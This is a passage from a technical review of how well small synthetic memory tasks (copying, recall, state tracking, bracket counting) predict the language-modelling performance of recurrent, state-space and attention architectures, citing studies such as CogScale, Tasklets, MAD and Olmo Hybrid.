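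Shen and colleagues also enlarged the state of existing models with about 1.3 billion parameters. They expanded four layers, which increased the total state by half, and then trained both the expanded and the unmodified models on another 10 billion tokens. In tests that required finding a piece of information in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, average accuracy was 42.2% with the larger state and 26.0% without it. For Mamba-2, the figures were 39.2% and 33.2%.

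The larger state helped much less on questions about texts of at most 2,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 45.1% for the first model and from 49.5% to 50.1% for Mamba-2. The tests differ in more than length, but we would expect these results if state size limits accuracy only when there is a lot to remember.

Enlarging a model's state can make the model worse if too little training follows. Shen and colleagues had to reset some weights in every layer they expanded. When they expanded too many layers, performance fell sharply because the additional training was too short for the new weights.

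As the copying experiments suggested, ordinary language training does not teach a model to make full use of its state, perhaps because text rarely requires recall. Only 1.7% of tokens in the text that Lindqvist and Orvieto used completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier in the same passage. For the last fifth of training, they inserted repeated sentences and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four recurrent architectures, without a change in state size. On rare pairs that had first occurred far back in the text, the recurrent models' loss was as low as that of an attention model with ordinary training. However, their average perplexity on two standard language tests rose by 2.0.

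## Whether probe scores predict performance on other tasks

Copying random symbols has little practical use in itself. Researchers use such tasks because one training run can take minutes, and they hope to learn something from the score about memory in general or about how well the same architecture would model language. This inference has at least three uses, and each needs its own evidence.

A researcher may rule out an architecture because it fails a small task. This is justified only if the architecture caused the failure, rather than the training or the size of the test network, and if the larger task requires the missing ability. A researcher may also use small tasks to rank architectures, which works only if the architectures come out in roughly the same order on language. A small task can also help find the cause of a known weakness in a language model. Arora and colleagues used their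 key-value task this way, after tracing most of the performance gap between attention and other language models to repeated pairs of tokens. Such an explanation is easier to check, because a change that fixes the failure on the small task should also improve the language model.

### Ruling out an architecture

In *CogScale*, Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026) propose a 14-task "sanity check" for new architectures before any large-scale training. The tasks include copying, reproducing each symbol after a fixed delay, and deciding whether a string of parentheses is valid. They tested seven architectures with budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 trainable parameters. Most had ten random starts at each of five learning rates. The table gives the lowest error for six of the architectures at two levels of difficulty.

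| Architecture | Copying, easier | Copying, harder | Parentheses, easier | Parentheses, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo state network | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GRU | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| xLSTM (a newer variant of the LSTM) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mamba | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Transformer (decoder only) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

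On copying, the echo state network ties for first at the easier level but comes second to last at the harder one, while Mamba improves. On parentheses, almost every architecture does better at the harder level, probably because that level also has 1,000 training sequences instead of 100.

The harder level of the copying task also uses eight symbols instead of three, which raises the error of random guessing from 0.67 to 0.875. The LSTM's average error was between 0.65 and 0.67 at the easier level and 0.87 at the harder one, regardless of the network's size. The typical LSTM therefore did about as well as random guessing at both levels, so the rise in the lowest LSTM error from 0.57 to 0.84 is weak evidence of how difficulty affects its memory.

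The echo state network did get worse, but its state may also have shrunk. Only the readout counts toward the parameter budget, so 10,000 parameters allow about 3,300 units with three outputs but only 1,250 with eight. A one-layer GRU with the same budget has a little over 50 units, which also makes the echo state network's perfect score at the easier level less surprising.

Bendi-Ouis and colleagues argue that an architecture that fails at sorting or selective copying (copying only the marked symbols), as the LSTM does, is "highly unlikely" to reason or generalize well with millions or billions of parameters. They don't test this claim. Their networks have at most 100,000 parameters, and they didn't train any of them on ordinary text.

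Another study contradicts the premise, at least for selective copying. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) trained one-layer networks with up to 6,144 units, and their LSTM reached 100% on that task. The failure in CogScale therefore came from the budget, the amount of data or the training. The LSTM was a poor language model in the same study, with far higher perplexity than any other architecture, so it would have been right to rule it out, though not because it can't copy selectively.

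### From one memory task to another

Architectures can rank in opposite orders on two tasks that both require memory for random symbols. At 100,000 parameters and the harder level, the average LSTM in CogScale reproduced each symbol after 15 steps without error, while Mamba got 12% wrong. On the copying task, the LSTM was no better than guessing, and Mamba's error was 25%. The delay in the first task never changes, so old symbols can move through the state at a constant rate. For copying, the network has to hold the whole string until a signal arrives and then reproduce it in order.

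Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Tasklets*, made a wider comparison of 24 architectures on 16 tasks. Their networks had roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters and trained on up to 100,000 examples per task. They trained each architecture on each task with one random seed and three learning rates, and a run took about seven minutes on one graphics card.

Networks that did well on recall also tended to do well on copying. Attention did best on both, followed closely by some delta-rule networks (the family that includes DeltaNet). Most diagonal networks (those that, like Mamba, can only scale each component of their state) did worse, as did the LSTM and the GRU.

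The order was reversed on state tracking, which requires a network to follow the effect of a series of updates. In one task, the network keeps a running total modulo 10. In another, it tracks how five objects are arranged after each of 128 rearrangements. The LSTM and the GRU scored far higher than the others, and the attention, delta-rule and diagonal networks all scored near zero. Choosing an architecture by its score on either copying or state tracking would therefore have led to a bad choice for the other.

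Some of this pattern may come from the size of the state. In the copying task, the network must reproduce 128 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 292, which is up to about 1,050 bits. The GRU's state has 256 numbers, the LSTM's 512 and DeltaNet's 4,096. To copy everything, the GRU would have to store about 4 bits in each number, the LSTM 2 bits and DeltaNet a quarter of a bit. The trained linear-attention layers of Lindqvist and Orvieto stored about 0.4 bits per number. From state size alone, we would expect DeltaNet to succeed and the other two to fail. But the two Mamba models have 8,192 numbers each and still did worse than several delta-rule networks, so how a network updates its state also matters.

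Counting was hard for almost every architecture, but most of them recognized the Dyck language. The Dyck strings have only one type of bracket, so a single counter is enough. The counting task requires a separate count for every token that has appeared, because the network reads 124 tokens before the task specifies which four of them to report on. A good score on the Dyck task therefore does not show that a network can do the bracket counting of Collins and colleagues, which requires ten counts at once.

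The scoring also differs between tasks. For copying, recall, counting and state tracking, a sequence counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. If a network gets 95% of 128 symbols right and its errors are independent, it gets a whole sequence right about 0.1% of the time. Most architectures did well on stack operations, but Zuhri and colleagues averaged over individual answers for that task, so the high scores could be due to either an easier task or more lenient scoring.

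Neither benchmark tests sequences longer than those in training. This is a serious gap for counting and bracket tasks, because LSTMs with nearly perfect scores at twice their training length failed at twenty times that length.

### Ranking architectures

The best evidence that small tasks can predict large-scale results comes from Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. Their set of tasks, called MAD, includes selective copying, memorization, three versions of key-value recall, and compression of a random sequence into a single vector. They trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and estimated the lowest perplexity each architecture could reach with a given amount of computation.

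Architectures with higher MAD scores tended to have lower perplexity. The rank correlation was particularly strong among architectures of the same class, such as variants of one design. Poli and colleagues also used the small tasks to find new mixtures of layers, with perplexity up to 20% lower than that of leading transformer, convolutional and recurrent models for the same amount of computation. They stress that the architectures compared must have the same total state size, or improvements on the small tasks may not carry over.

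Their procedure is less informative about whether low scores justify ruling an architecture out. They used the MAD scores to narrow the candidates before the compute-intensive training, so they would probably miss a design that did badly on the small tasks but would have made a good language model.

Dubinin and colleagues later tested a wider mix of architectures, including the LSTM, on MAD tasks. They also trained language models of about 210 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. In the table, the small-task score is the average over recall, selective copying and compression. The last two columns show the language models' scores on finding a fact in a longer text, where guessing gives 25%, and recognizing corrupted anagrams, where guessing gives 50%.

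| Model | Small tasks | Perplexity | Finding a fact | Anagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-diagonal network, blocks of 4 | 92.4% | 20.4 | 27.5% | 60.6% |
| LSTM | 91.6% | 31.6 | 23.0% | 52.1% |
| DeltaProduct | 91.1% | 17.2 | 99.0% | 40.8% |
| DeltaNet | 88.9% | 16.6 | 99.0% | 33.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 84.4% | 18.7 | 28.5% | 62.7% |

The block-diagonal network is one of the paper's own designs, in which units within the same small group can influence one another directly. Counting every block size and variant, 11 models have both a small-task accuracy and a perplexity score. The rank correlation between high accuracy and low perplexity is about −0.1 for all 11 and 0.1 without the LSTM, so the small tasks were practically useless for ranking these models by perplexity.

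Probe scores predicted performance better among models of one design. In another of the new networks, each component depends on its own last one, two, four or eight values. The version using two values did best on both the small tasks and language, followed by four, eight and one. This agrees with what Poli and colleagues found within architecture classes, but there were only four models, and two and four were almost tied on the small tasks.

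The most striking case is recall, where the LSTM, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet all scored 100% on the small task. When the three were trained as language models, DeltaNet found the hidden fact 99% of the time, while the other two did about as well as guessing. The small task could not predict this difference because all three had perfect scores. A network that can learn recall when it trains on nothing else may also fail to learn it from web text, where learning other things reduces the loss more.

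Dubinin and colleagues think low perplexity depends mostly on knowing local structure and retrieving earlier associations, and very little on state tracking. This fits their anagram results, in which the two best language models did worse than guessing.

A weak correlation with perplexity might also mean that perplexity is a poor measure. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) makes this argument, reporting that averages over standard benchmarks can hide differences in retrieval that show up with only 500 tokens of background text, and that training loss is a poor guide to skills of this kind. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports gaps as large as 90% against 5% on artificial tasks, whereas models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text fail even the simplest two-step reasoning. Comparing models on text cannot test a prediction about a skill that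 none of them has learned from text. This objection is fair, but it does not explain why the small recall task also failed to predict how well the language models of Dubinin and colleagues could retrieve a fact.

### Explaining a difference between language models

Merrill and colleagues combined small tasks with large-scale training in their work on Olmo Hybrid, whose recurrent layers are a version of Gated DeltaNet (DeltaNet with a forget gate). One small task was to track five variables through a series of swaps, and another was to look up one bit in a long list. A third combined the two, so that the swaps determined which bit to look up. The transformer was nearly perfect at looking up bits but failed at tracking swaps. The recurrent model could track swaps, but its lookup accuracy fell from 83% to 68% when the list grew from 64 to 128 bits. The hybrid was essentially perfect on all three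 tasks.

The hybrid was also the better language model. The 7-billion-parameter version matched the transformer Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the same ability explains both results. In their theory, language consists of many small subtasks, and an architecture that can represent more of them learns more from the same data.

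This was testable because the ability to track swaps depends on the range of one factor. When Gated DeltaNet reads a token, it multiplies the part of its state along a certain direction by 1 − β, setting aside the forget gate. Since β is between 0 and 1, this part can shrink but never change sign. If the layer uses 2β instead, the factor can go down to −1, so the update can have a negative eigenvalue. The layer can then exchange two stored values p and q, because reversing the sign of p − q while leaving p + q unchanged turns p into q and q into p.

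The table shows how much this detail matters. Guessing scores 20% on the swap task. The last column gives the loss in bits per byte of text (lower is better) for models with about a billion parameters on mathematics, code and question answering.

| Model | Negative eigenvalues | Tracking 128 swaps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | yes | nearly perfect | 0.677 |
| Recurrent | no | 22% | 0.674 |
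| Hybrid | yes | nearly perfect | 0.669 |
| Hybrid | no | 36% | 0.667 |

Without negative eigenvalues, the models could no longer track long series of swaps, but they were just as good at language. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this as a "potential disagreement with theory". Gated DeltaNet may help language models for another reason, such as more stable training or other advantages in what it can represent. Hybrids with Mamba-2 layers, which are more limited in theory, did have a higher loss, at 0.698. But Mamba-2 differs from Gated DeltaNet in several ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than removing a single feature.

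Scores on the recall task also did not predict whether the purely recurrent model or the transformer would have the lower loss. The recurrent model was worse at looking up bits, yet it had the lower loss at all seven sizes between 60 million and a billion parameters. Part of this advantage may come from differences in parameter count, because models at the same nominal size did not have exactly the same number of parameters.

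The same detail may have affected the Tasklets results. Zuhri and colleagues list one of their delta-rule networks, Gated DeltaProduct, as having no negative eigenvalues. Its poor result on state tracking may therefore be due to that setting rather than to delta-rule networks in general.

### Solving a benchmark with little or no training

Doubts about long-delay benchmarks predate these studies. In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that random guessing could solve several tasks that other researchers had used to demonstrate long-term memory. They repeatedly drew all the weights of a small network at random until it classified the training sequences correctly. On some tasks, this was faster than the published learning algorithms. If one random network in 1,000 solves a task, guessing takes about 1,000 attempts on average, however long the delay. For their own LSTM experiments,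 they therefore preferred tasks that need many weights or very precise weights.

Even some of those tasks require less than they seem to. Jaeger (2012), in *Long Short-Term Memory in Echo State Networks*, tested echo state networks on these tasks, training only the readouts. In the addition task, a network reads more than 10,000 random numbers and must output the average of the two that carry a marker. A 100-unit echo state network solved it in all 100 trials. Its largest error was 0.0034, and errors up to 0.04 were acceptable.

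However, the solution was extremely fragile. The readout weights had an average size of 1.6 billion, so a disturbance of one billionth in a typical unit would have changed the answer by about 1.6. As in the reconstruction of a single vector, a network can get a full score on a task without noise using a memory that would be useless in a noisy system.

In another task, the network reads one of two possible symbols, followed by 999 distractors drawn from 98 others, and must then output the first symbol. Jaeger found that the best setting for the recurrent weights was zero, which left no connections between units. Each unit kept a slowly fading sum of its own inputs. With 150 units and 100 symbols, the symbols' random input vectors are linearly independent, so a linear readout can tell whether a given symbol has occurred. That is enough to identify the first symbol, because neither of the two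 possible symbols is among the distractors. The timing of the first symbol doesn't matter, and a longer delay makes the task hardly any harder.

Jaeger also varied how much effort went into preparing the networks. In one task, the network had to reproduce a pattern of five bits after 200 steps. With one common scale for all inputs, he needed 2,000 units. With separate scales for different kinds of input, a 200-unit network succeeded in 87 of 100 trials. When he also built oscillations into the internal weights, 200 units were enough every time. For a pattern of about 23 bits, separate input scales reduced the required size from 8,000 units to 2,000, with three failures. The experimenter's skill can therefore change the required size tenfold, so it is risky to compare one group's carefully tuned network with another group's baseline. Gradient training has the same problem, since recurrent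 models did well on recall tasks only within a narrow range of learning rates.

### Random symbols and natural text

Random symbols prevent the parameters from supplying what the state has forgotten, but they are unlike almost anything a network would meet in practice.

Each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains 15 bits, and earlier tokens don't help predict it. Text is far more predictable. In the study by Dubinin and colleagues, DeltaNet reached a perplexity of 16.6, which corresponds to about 4 bits per token. At that rate, storing a passage of 1,000 tokens exactly would take about 4,000 bits, compared with 15,000 for random tokens. To store text this compactly, the network must leave out whatever its parameters can reconstruct. Lindqvist and Orvieto's language model correctly predicted about half the tokens of a passage it had never seen, so its state would mainly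 have to help with the other half.

Exact storage is also rarely necessary. A reader who has forgotten the wording of a paragraph can usually continue the text if they remember the names, the topic and a few facts. A network that copies random strings perfectly may therefore have far more capacity than it needs for text, and one that fails to copy them may still store enough information. An architecture's rank can also depend on the length of the test sequences, since the size of the state matters only when there is a lot to remember.

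Text is also harder than random symbols because nothing in a long report marks the sentence that a later question will be about. In selective copying, a marker or a special noise symbol shows which tokens matter, and in bracket counting the bracket type does. With text, the network has to learn from its training data which details tend to matter later, and it has to select what to keep before it receives the question.
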